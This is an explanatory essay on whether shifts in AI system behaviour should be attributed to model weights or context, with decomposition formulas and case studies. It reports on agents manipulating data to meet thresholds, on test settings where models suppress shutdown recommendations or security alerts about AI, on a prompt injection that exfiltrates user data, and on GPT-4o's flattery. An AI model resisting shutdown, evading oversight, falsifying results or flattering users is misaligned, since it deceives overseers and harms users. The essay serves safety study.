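# Does It Matter for AI Safety Practice Whether a Change in Behaviour Comes from the Model or from Its Context?

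## What can change in a deployed AI system, and the two views

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the hardware, software, instructions and input that surround it in use. Examples include ChatGPT and a shop's support assistant that runs on a model rented from another company. The behaviour of such systems changes over time. For example, an assistant may start granting a request it used to refuse, or a coding tool that used to run its tests before finishing may stop doing so. A behaviour shift is a change over time in how often a system does something. An attribution is a claim about which part of the system caused the shift.

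People who work on AI safety can take two views of whether the source of a change in behaviour matters. On the behaviour-only view, asking whether the change comes from the model or its context adds nothing, because users experience the behaviour of the whole system, and that is what needs to be measured and repaired. On the attribution view, what to repair, who is responsible for the harm and what to monitor afterwards all depend on the source.

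### From training to product

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, the organisation that builds the model (its developer) runs an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gives too little probability to the token that actually came next. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example "to be or not to …". If the network confidently predicts "the", the algorithm changes the weights so that "be" is more likely next time.

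After pre-training, a network can continue almost any text, but it has not learned to refuse harmful requests. So developers add post-training. In one common form, people rate the network's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A model, in the strict sense, is the network with one particular set of weights.

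Context is everything besides the weights that shapes an output. It includes the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and use the resulting probabilities to pick each token. Always picking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, so many services pick at random from among the likely ones. The same weights can seem cautious or inventive depending on how wide a range of tokens the service draws from.

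The scaffolding surrounds the serving stack and consists of the tools, memory, default settings and system prompt that a product fixes around the model. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the product places before every conversation. The operator, the company that puts the model into a product, usually writes these instructions and is sometimes also the developer. The rest is live input, which is whatever users, documents and tools send to the model during use.

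Suppose a shop's support assistant starts promising refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The developer may have released new weights after training the model to please customers more. The company that hosts the model may have changed how it picks tokens, so that unlikely answers come up more often. Someone at the shop may have deleted the line about refunds from the system prompt. Or the system may be unchanged, and customers may have learned from a forum which wording gets them a refund. A transcript of one bad conversation could look the same in all four cases.

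A simple comparison can sometimes show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the system around it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people ran the downloaded weights on their own machines, and concludes that a layer of filtering or rewriting around the model caused them. Running the weights alone is the right test, but it would take many runs to show that the weights contributed nothing.

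### Where the model ends

Suppose the shop puts the same system prompt before every customer message, and no customer can remove it. Is the prompt then part of "the model"? To the customer, the system is a fixed rule that turns messages into answers, and the answers don't show whether the instruction to be brief is in a text file or in the weights.

Researchers can in fact move it from one to the other. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described a method called context distillation. Write p₀(X | C) for the probabilities that the original model gives to a text X when the prompt C comes first. The researchers then train new weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

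D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they agree. If training drives it to zero, the new model without the prompt gives the same probabilities as the old model with it. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, used the same idea on a range of prompts, often with as little as five minutes of training. When they baked in worked examples of reasoning, the new models came within 1.4% of the prompted originals' accuracy on every test.

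*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers a more theoretical argument for the same conclusion. It shows that when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes an input with some context in front of it, this is mathematically equivalent to processing the input alone with slightly altered weights. The alteration depends on the context and is not saved, so the weights file stays the same. But the equivalence makes it hard to maintain that a prompt and a weight change are different in kind.

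So the line between model and context is partly a convention, but it still marks real differences. When Bhargava and colleagues gave some of their baked models the original prompt again, its effect grew stronger. On some tests, the baked model with its prompt outscored the original model with the same prompt. Two systems that had nearly matched thus behaved differently once their input changed. The two kinds of change also require different access, since the shop can rewrite its prompt in a minute, but only someone who holds the weights can retrain them.

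Drawing the line at the weights lets anyone with two copies compare them and learn for certain whether the model changed. The shop's prompt then counts as context, even if it stays the same for years. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw the line differently in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which proposes a scheme for investigating harm done by AI agents, systems that act through tools as well as answering. They group the system prompt and the scaffolding code with training data and training methods as "system factors", because all of these stay the same from one use to the next. The task, the tools and the incoming information are "contextual factors". They admit that the boundary blurs, and advise filing a doubtful factor wherever that best helps to find a corrective action.

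### The case that only behaviour matters

The behaviour-only view starts from the idea that harm occurs through a system's behaviour. A customer who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is no better off if the advice came from the system prompt rather than the weights.

The point has a simple mathematical form. The deployment distribution is the range of situations that a system meets in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Let D(c) be the share of use that falls in situation c, P(y | c) the probability that the whole system responds with y in that situation, and h(c, y) the harm if it does. The expected harm is then

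R = Σ_c D(c) · Σ_y P(y | c) · h(c, y)

P describes the system as a whole, with no separate terms for weights and prompt. If two systems have the same P in every situation that ever occurs, they carry the same risk in those situations, even if they work differently inside.

The same reasoning applies to repairs. The shop can go back to the old weights, add a line to the prompt, or have a second program check every promise of money before it goes out. It can measure how often forbidden refunds occur with each repair and keep the one that works best for its price. The shop doesn't have to know the cause first, and the best repair may well be to a different part of the system from the one that caused the problem. For example, a line in the prompt can suppress a habit the model learned in training, and further training can teach a model to ignore a bad source of documents.

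Experiments also give reason to distrust general statements about what "the model" is like. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two office jobs with almost the same steps: analyse raw experimental data, check whether it meets certain statistical thresholds, and write a report. When the job was to prepare a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, often by manipulating the data so that it met the thresholds. When the same models prepared a grant renewal for the US National Science Foundation, they misbehaved in 4.5% of runs. With only one pair of scenarios, the institutional setting is only a likely explanation for the gap. Still, judging the models' honesty from either job alone would have given a badly wrong prediction of their behaviour in the other.

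*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about tests that put questions to a bare model. Models often change their answers a great deal when testers reword a question without changing its meaning. Answers that unstable can hardly be a valid measure of anything as subtle as safety, and they are a poor basis for predicting what the same model will do inside an agent's scaffolding. Someone with the behaviour-only view would conclude that testers should test the system people will actually use.

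The view is rooted in pragmatism. The American philosopher William James opened his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* with an argument among campers. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree trying to see it, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The campers disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means in practice, and that once this is settled there is nothing left to argue about. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, he does not, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. In general, James held that one should ask what practical difference it would make if either side were right, and that where nobody can find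 any, "all dispute is idle".

James's squirrel argument, applied to whether a change comes from the model or the context, leads to the behaviour-only view, provided that no practical difference turns up. But James was equally firm that if a dispute is serious, the people in it ought to be able to show a practical difference that follows from one side's being right. He borrowed an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who imagined people in primitive times arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. The answer to that question makes no practical difference, but a baker who learns that the cause is yeast knows not to kill it with boiling water.

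### The case for attribution

The attribution view amounts to three claims that such differences exist. They are separate, and somebody could accept one and reject the others.

The claim about remedy is that people who know the cause know where to intervene. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. Two contributing factors are the malicious page and the system's failure to clean its inputs well enough. Each could be fixed in a different way, by different people.

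Trial and measurement would in principle find the same repairs as attribution, but they take a lot of testing, especially for rare faults. To be 95% confident that a fault now occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 test conversations without the fault occurring, and needs them again for every candidate repair. Correctly attributing the fault to the model or its context leaves fewer repairs to test. It also guards against repairs that work only briefly, such as a prompt line that suppresses forbidden refunds until customers find new wording. Attribution is worth very little when the fault is common and there are only two remedies, both easy to try.

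The claim about responsibility concerns people. The shop may well have grounds to complain to the developer if the developer shipped new weights without notice, but not if the shop deleted its own refund policy from the prompt. On the behaviour-only view, P and R don't show who is responsible, because they describe the system as a whole and several organisations contributed to it.

A drift monitor is a repeated measurement meant to show that a system's behaviour has changed. If the developer asks the bare model the same 500 questions every night, the results will never reflect the shop's deleted prompt line or the forum post that changed what customers write. If the shop instead counts forbidden refunds in real conversations, all four causes will show up, but the count won't distinguish between them. Which monitor is worth running depends on where changes tend to come from, and past attributions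 are the main evidence about that.

All three claims rest on an argument about prediction. Equal risk across the deployment distribution means equal risk in the situations that have occurred, at the rates at which they occurred, but next month's customers will bring new situations. If the refunds came from new weights, the same eagerness to please will probably appear in the shop's other uses of that model and in other companies' products, whereas the effect of a change to the shop's prompt should be confined to the shop. The baked models are a laboratory example, since equal behaviour in one set of conditions did not guarantee equal behaviour in another.

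For this to work, weights must carry tendencies that hold across situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, offer some evidence that they do. They took a small open model and used a tool that splits its internal activity into many components, called features. For each of the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly use, they looked for a feature that is active in descriptions of one kind of reaction and mostly inactive in descriptions of the opposite reaction to the same situation. The feature for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the researchers reworded everything, the counts were 349 and 20. They then strengthened or weakened each feature, and the model's advice shifted in the matching direction across a separate, varied set of situations, while its answers stayed coherent.

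The experiment used one model with eight billion weights, small by current standards, and researchers caused the shifts by intervening on its internals, so it doesn't show that behaviour shifts in real products run through features like these. It does make it plausible that something inside the model persists from one situation to another, which the attribution view requires and the behaviour-only view does not.

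### Person and environment

In the 1930s the psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote human behaviour as a function of the person and the environment, B = f(P, E), and insisted that every psychological event depends on both, in proportions that differ from case to case. The formula describes a language model rather literally if P stands for the weights and E for the context.

Psychologists continued to argue after Lewin's formula about whether the person or the situation has more influence on behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* describes the intense "person-situation debate" that followed the rise of situationism in the late 1960s and 1970s and called into question whether traditional personality traits exist. Walter Mischel had pointed out in 1968 that measures of personality rarely correlated with behaviour above 0.30 or 0.40. Defenders of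 traits later calculated that the effects of situations in the most famous experiments were about the same size. Most personality researchers now accept both influences. The situation is the better predictor of what somebody will do on one occasion, while traits better predict their pattern of behaviour over many occasions.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) adapted the situationist experiments to language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed short, morally irrelevant passages about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral choices. Unpleasant passages made models less likely to choose the action that follows a common moral rule. In one small model, the average drop was more than 30% in scenarios where the right choice was clear. Several of the effects on GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four tested, were too small to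 distinguish from chance.

Proportions also differ between models, as Lewin would have expected. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety tests, with and without three kinds of scaffolding. Two of the three changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, has the model work on each piece separately and merges the results. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Some of this is an artefact of testing, because splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces. Even so, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions with the same scaffolding and questions.

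That result does not fully support either view. Attributing a shift to "the scaffolding" explains little when the same scaffolding has the opposite effect on another model. Statisticians call this an interaction, which here means the part of a shift that appears only when both the model and the context have changed. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which is close to the behaviour-only view. Yet Gringras could only discover the reversal by holding the scaffolding fixed and swapping the model, as someone looking for an attribution would do. Psychologists cannot run the same person twice from the same starting state, but this is routine with a model. Experiments can therefore at least investigate how much of a shift belongs to the model and how much to the context, and there is a formula for dividing it between them.

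### What people have argued in print

Nobody seems to have published the two views as opposing positions in this form. The closest match is a 2024 exchange about where safety work should be done.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a safety question makes little sense until somebody specifies the setting in which a model will run. Their main example is phishing, email that tricks people into opening something harmful. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

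They agree with the behaviour-only view that judging a model on its own settles little. But they are writing about misuse, and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They never say that it is pointless to ask where a change in behaviour came from. They come closer to the other view on responsibility. They suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it would make blame easy to assign, since a company would be liable if its model's guarantees failed and not otherwise. Without that, they write, the question of responsibility becomes "extremely messy".

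Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, that telling which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This fits the attribution view's claim about remedy but is weaker, because O'Keefe does not argue that where a fault arose determines where to fix it.

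*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) approaches the behaviour-only view differently. It argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is about "robust reasonable compliance", and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Someone who accepts both claims could still want to know whether a problem came from the weights or the prompt. The argument from prediction also applies, because "robust" compliance has to cover situations that nobody has tried yet.

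### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who or what a behaviour belongs to, which intervention would change it, and who is responsible for it.

The shop's refunds show that what caused a behaviour, what fixes it and who is liable for it can be separate questions with different answers. Suppose the assistant started promising refunds because the model's weights were updated. The shop can stop it within the hour, at no cost, by adding one line to the system prompt. As the operator, the shop still owes customers the refunds its assistant has already promised.

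The question of whether a behaviour "really" belongs to the model or to its context seems most like James's squirrel dispute. The answer depends on where one draws the line between the two, and prompt baking can move a behaviour from the context into the model with little change that a customer would notice. Where model and context interact, the question may have no single answer even once the line is agreed. Asked on its own, apart from any practical question, it is idle by James's test.

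Which intervention would change the behaviour is an empirical question. People answer it by altering one part of the system, running it again and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Several interventions may work, in which case the answer is a list of them with the trade-offs of each.

Which organisation is responsible for a change in behaviour depends on what each one promised, knew and could have prevented. It also depends on the law, which in the European Union gives developers and operators different duties. The technical cause is part of the evidence, but seldom all of it. For example, a developer that warned its customers about a fault in the model's weights is in a different position from one that hid the same fault.

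## How a shift can be divided between model and context

Suppose a developer counts one kind of misbehaviour, such as encouraging a distressed user's false beliefs. As before, D(c) is the share of use that falls in situation c. Write m(c) for the model's rate in that situation, meaning the probability that it misbehaves there. The overall rate B adds up, over all situations, how common each one is times how often the model misbehaves in it:

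B = Σ_c D(c) · m(c)

Let a subscript 0 mark the old values and 1 the new ones, and let Δ stand for new minus old. Replacing D₁ with D₀ + ΔD and m₁ with m₀ + Δm, and multiplying out, splits the shift B₁ − B₀ into three parts:

- model change at the old frequencies: Σ_c D₀(c) · Δm(c)
- frequency change at the old rates: Σ_c ΔD(c) · m₀(c)
- interaction: Σ_c ΔD(c) · Δm(c)

If the model stays the same, every Δm is zero and only the frequency change remains. Only the model change remains if people go on using the system as before, and the interaction can be nonzero only if both the model and its use change. The rates also depend on the scaffolding and the serving stack, so the formula separates the effect of the weights from that of the mix of live input only while the scaffolding and serving stack stay fixed. A change to the system prompt would need its own term.

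Demographers have used this arithmetic since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to compare death rates. A town full of retired people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if its residents are healthier at every age. Kitagawa's method separates the effect of the age mix, which corresponds to D, from the effect of the death rates at each age, which correspond to m. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder used linear regression to build a similar method for studying pay gaps. It divides a gap into a part due to differences in workers' characteristics and a part due to differences in how pay depends on those characteristics.

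*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is a category and the model is fitted by ordinary linear regression. Counting misbehaviour by type of chat fits that case. Kitagawa's version also needs only rates and proportions, not individual records, so a shop and the developer of its model could do the calculation together without sharing any customer's conversation.

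Public health researchers have names for the two main parts. *Decomposing mental health inequities* distinguishes differential exposure, where one group faces harmful conditions more often, from differential vulnerability, where the same conditions affect one group more. An assistant's exposure rises when more of its users are in distress, and its vulnerability rises when new weights make it handle distress worse.

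### A worked example

An assistant misbehaves in 1% of ordinary chats and 5% of long emotional ones. Its developer replaces the model with one that still misbehaves in 1% of ordinary chats, but in 15% of long emotional ones. Meanwhile, long emotional chats grow from 10% to 30% of use. The overall rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. It is now 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.2%, a rise of 3.8 percentage points.

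If only the model had changed, its extra 10 points would have applied to a tenth of all chats, adding 1.0 point. If only the frequencies had changed, a fifth of all chats would have moved from a situation with a 1% rate to one with a 5% rate, adding 0.8 points. The remaining 2.0 points come from the interaction between the two changes, because the extra 10 points also apply to the fifth of chats that are newly long and emotional. More than half of the rise therefore required both changes.

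The numbers are invented, but the mix of live input does change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a similarity score that is near 0 when two collections of text differ greatly and near 1 when they are alike. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places only 0.05. They also trained small models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the same setting as the test. The comparisons measured the quality of answers rather than misbehaviour, but they give a reason to expect that a model's record with one set of users won't carry over to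 the next.

Anyone who wants only two shares, one for the model and one for the mix, has to put the interaction somewhere. The four possible combinations show the difficulty:

| | Old mix (90/10) | New mix (70/30) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| New model | 2.4% | 5.2% |

Changing the model first raises the rate from 1.4% to 2.4%, and changing the mix then raises it to 5.2%, so the model accounts for 1.0 percentage point of the rise and the mix for 2.8. Changing the mix first raises the rate to 2.2%, so the mix accounts for 0.8 points and the model for the remaining 3.0. The model's share of the rise is therefore 26% or 79%, depending on the order, and the data provide no basis for choosing an order.

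The usual compromise comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing what a group of players earns together by giving each player the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the model change and the mix change. The model change is credited with (1.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.0 points and the mix change with (0.8 + 2.8) / 2 = 1.8 points. Kitagawa's two-part version gives the same answer because it multiplies each change by the average of the old and new values of the other quantity.

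*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this average combines. The shares add up to the total, the order of calculation makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the shares are linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles them. The paper also shows that when two factors interact, each gets half of the interaction, which is why the model's 1.0 becomes 2.0 and the mix's 0.8 becomes 1.8. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so weights, system prompt and live input already require eight.

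These are good reasons to use the Shapley average if one must publish a single pair of shares. But no experiment on this assistant would produce a change of 2.0 points. Installing the new model while the old mix lasted would have added 1.0 point. The developer would have seen roughly that increase by testing the new model on last month's chats, so the figure bears on what the developer could have foreseen. Going back to the old weights now would take away 3.0 points.

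### Shares and remedies

Restoring the old model lowers the rate to 2.2%, a drop of 3.0 percentage points. Restoring the old mix, perhaps by directing most long emotional chats to another service, lowers it to 2.4%, a drop of 2.8 points. The two drops add up to 5.8 points, more than the whole rise of 3.8, because either remedy alone removes the interaction and the sum counts it twice.

Epidemiologists are used to causal shares that add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* paraphrases an example from Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights in a house shine because there are bulbs, wires, switches, a power grid and a power source. The house goes dark if any one of these is missing, so each of the five is 100% responsible for the light, and the total is 500%.

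A factor can explain almost none of the variation in an outcome and still be the best place to intervene. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability. The disease requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Almost everybody eats such a diet and few people have the genes, so genes explain virtually all of the variation in who falls ill. Yet doctors prevent the disability by changing the diet. Similarly, a system prompt shared by all of a product's customers explains none of the variation between them, but rewriting it may still solve their problem.

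The shares also depend on the range of conditions a study tests. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in their self-rated scores, and the choice of model explained 0.3%. The personas ranged from low to high intensity, so they were bound to produce large differences. If every run had used the same persona, the persona's share would have been zero.

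So the shares assigned to model and context are partly a matter of convention, but a remedy's effect on a particular system is not. An engineer choosing between remedies needs to know what the rate would be after each one. For example, a safeguard that cut the new model's rate in long emotional chats to 2% would bring the total rate to 1.3%, lower than before anything changed. This supports the behaviour-only view that repairs should be compared by their results. It also gives some support to the attribution view, because all four entries in the table come from changing the model and the mix separately.

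### What logs cannot separate

A developer with only a log of past chats could fill in the table wrongly. Suppose the weights never changed, and that long emotional chats come in a mild form, where the model never misbehaves, and a severe form, where it misbehaves 20% of the time. If the severe form grew from a quarter of these chats to three quarters, the misbehaviour rate for the category would rise from 5% to 15%. The log would look exactly like the worked example, so the developer using the formula would wrongly attribute this rise to a change in the model. Without categories, the developer would attribute the whole 3.8 points to the model.

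A developer can separate the model's share of a shift from the context's by giving the same conversations to the old and the new weights, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations through a new model. For a single incident, resampling from the recorded conversation serves a similar purpose.

Machine-learning researchers worked on a related problem before chatbots were common. Their model usually stays fixed while the world changes around it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, took a model that predicts from census data whether somebody has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into three parts:

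- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia.
- People of the same description may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

Each part of the shift needs a different repair. If hard cases have become more common, giving them more weight in the old data may be enough. If the link between people's descriptions and their jobs has changed, the developer may need new data from Maryland or new variables. If the new data includes unfamiliar kinds of people, the developer should survey those groups specifically. These differences illustrate the attribution view's claim about remedies. However, Cai and colleagues concede that the line between an increase in hard cases and the arrival of new ones can be somewhat arbitrary.

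Their method compares the two states only on kinds of people who are reasonably common in both, because West Virginia's records contain nothing about kinds of people who don't live there. A chatbot's logs have the same gap when users start a new kind of conversation, since they don't include the old model's rate of the behaviour in such conversations. But a developer that kept the old weights can run them on the new conversations and measure that rate.

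In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied the Shapley average to such drops in performance. They divided each drop among the separate processes that produce the data, such as the one that determines patients' ages and the one that determines their vital signs given their ages. The method estimates how well the model would perform under each combination of old and new processes, then averages each process's effect over the orders in which the processes could be switched from old to new.

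The researchers also show why the figures alone are not enough to make an attribution. In one of their examples, a model predicts Y from X, and its error grows by the same amount in two different cases. In the first, X influences Y and the distribution of X has shifted, so the right attribution is to X. In the second, Y influences X and the distribution of Y has shifted, so the right attribution is to Y. Choosing between them requires knowing, or assuming, whether X influences Y or Y influences X.

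One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, with training data from hospitals in the American Midwest and test data from the South. Many older patients had been deliberately removed from the training data, so one cause of the drop in performance was known in advance. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining then shrank the drop by 36.6%, and worked better than merging all the data or retraining on the few Southern records available. The correct attribution led to a better repair here, but this was a simulation with a planted fault, and the repair shrank the drop by somewhat more than the share attributed to age.

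### Twelve factors in the context

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the largest experiment of this kind on language models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) examined what leads models to "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that the people in charge would disapprove of. They built 11 simulated work settings. In one, an assistant selects messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down. In another, a spam filter can dismiss a security alert about an AI system.

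The researchers varied 12 features of the context independently of one another and recorded 628,653 runs across 23 models, the newest of them from late 2025. Six factors are strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that pursues goals and weighs consequences:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
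- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is private

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The six non-strategic factors, which do not change those incentives, are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label the model is told to put on its reasoning.

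A regression then estimated the effect of each factor on the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with the humans' goals, each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5 (the odds ratio), depending on how capable the models were. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 2% to about 3%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Among the non-strategic factors, the instructions about misaligned behaviour and about independence had the largest effects.

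Whether two factors interact also depends on whether their effects are measured in odds or in percentage points. Suppose each factor has an odds ratio of 1.5, and the rate without them is 10%. Either one alone raises the rate to 14.3%, and both together raise it to 20%. In percentage points this is an interaction, because the combined increase of 10 points is larger than the two separate increases added together, which come to 8.6. In odds there is no interaction, because each factor multiplies the odds by 1.5 whether or not the other is present. The main regression assumes no interaction in the odds. The researchers looked for a few interactions and found none that were significant, but they did not investigate further.

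To compare the two groups of factors, they used the same average as in the worked example. L measures how well a regression predicts the recorded behaviour when it uses only the strategic factors (L_s), only the non-strategic ones (L_n), all twelve (L_all) or none (L_0):

strategic share = [ (L_s − L_0) + (L_all − L_n) ] / [ 2 · (L_all − L_0) ]

The numerator is the sum of the strategic factors' contribution when they enter first and their contribution when they enter last. For the 17 models with enough data, the share averaged slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

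All twelve factors belong to the context, so this split is within the context, not between context and model. Like all such splits, it depends on which factors are chosen. UK AISI warns in its summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that the exact split is "somewhat arbitrary" and that other factors might have produced a different one. The split also depends on the choice of settings. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out four settings in which the unsanctioned behaviour was arguably defensible, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable half of the models.

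The experiment is also weak evidence of how often unsanctioned behaviour occurs in use. The first versions of the settings usually produced none, so the researchers revised them until some appeared, and they put a goal conflict into three quarters of the runs to get more of it. In the formula's terms, the study provides evidence about how m responds to the context, but the researchers chose D themselves.

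### What sensitivity to context reveals about a model

In the worked example, moving from an ordinary chat to a long emotional one raises the old model's rate by 4 points and the new model's by 14. The emotional content is part of the context, but the difference between the two increases comes from the weights, because the two kinds of chat were the same for both models. If a developer answered complaints by saying that the model misbehaves only in emotional chats, that would still describe a fault in the model.

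Järviniemi and colleagues base their method on this point. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a test designed to provoke resistance. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easily led that a suitable prompt could get it to do almost anything. Either explanation fits the rate of resistance in that one test. Removing the threat to the model while keeping everything else the same helps tell them apart. A tendency towards self-preservation should then affect the model's behaviour less, but there is no particular reason to expect a change if the model is merely following the prompt's lead.

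The same reasoning applies to good results. A new model that rarely interferes with its shutdown may be less inclined to keep itself running, or it may just have learned to leave established procedures alone. These tendencies look the same in a shutdown test but predict different behaviour when a threat takes another form. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how much a model's behaviour changes depending on whether its interference could affect the outcome. This method uses only behavioural evidence, which is consistent with the behaviour-only view, but it provides the kind of knowledge about the model that the attribution view depends on.

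However, sensitivity to goal conflict does not by itself show a model's motive. The three Claude 4.5 models reacted especially strongly to goal conflict, largely because of one setting in which a manager asks an email assistant to send an urgent objection to a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often held it back and asked the manager to confirm, which the study counted as unsanctioned. Some of their written reasoning reads like ordinary caution about a dispute between colleagues. They also often said they suspected they were being tested, which makes it harder to say how they would behave at work.

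Across the models, it made only a small difference whether the act would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the behaviour, and that models respond more to whatever stands out in the story. But the clues about consequences were subtle, sometimes only a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day, while the conflicts and threats filled several paragraphs. A model could therefore have missed the clues, even if consequences would have influenced its behaviour had it noticed them.

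## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT: trained habits patched by instructions

If the source of a behaviour decides the remedy, developers should repair a trained habit with more training. OpenAI has described two such habits in ChatGPT in enough detail to check this. It traced both to rewards used in training, but much of its response was to change instructions. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so neither case tests how responsibility should be divided when the developer and operator are different companies.

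### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. Many users soon posted examples of the model's extravagant praise on social media. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for comments on an outline and being told the material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more serious effects, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

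OpenAI had made the update with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that scores each of the model's answers on several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts towards the total score.

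For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 point. If it counts for only 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points, so training pushes the model's weights toward flattery even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

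The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. This interaction is like the one between model and mix in the worked example, but it arose among several changes to the training of one model.

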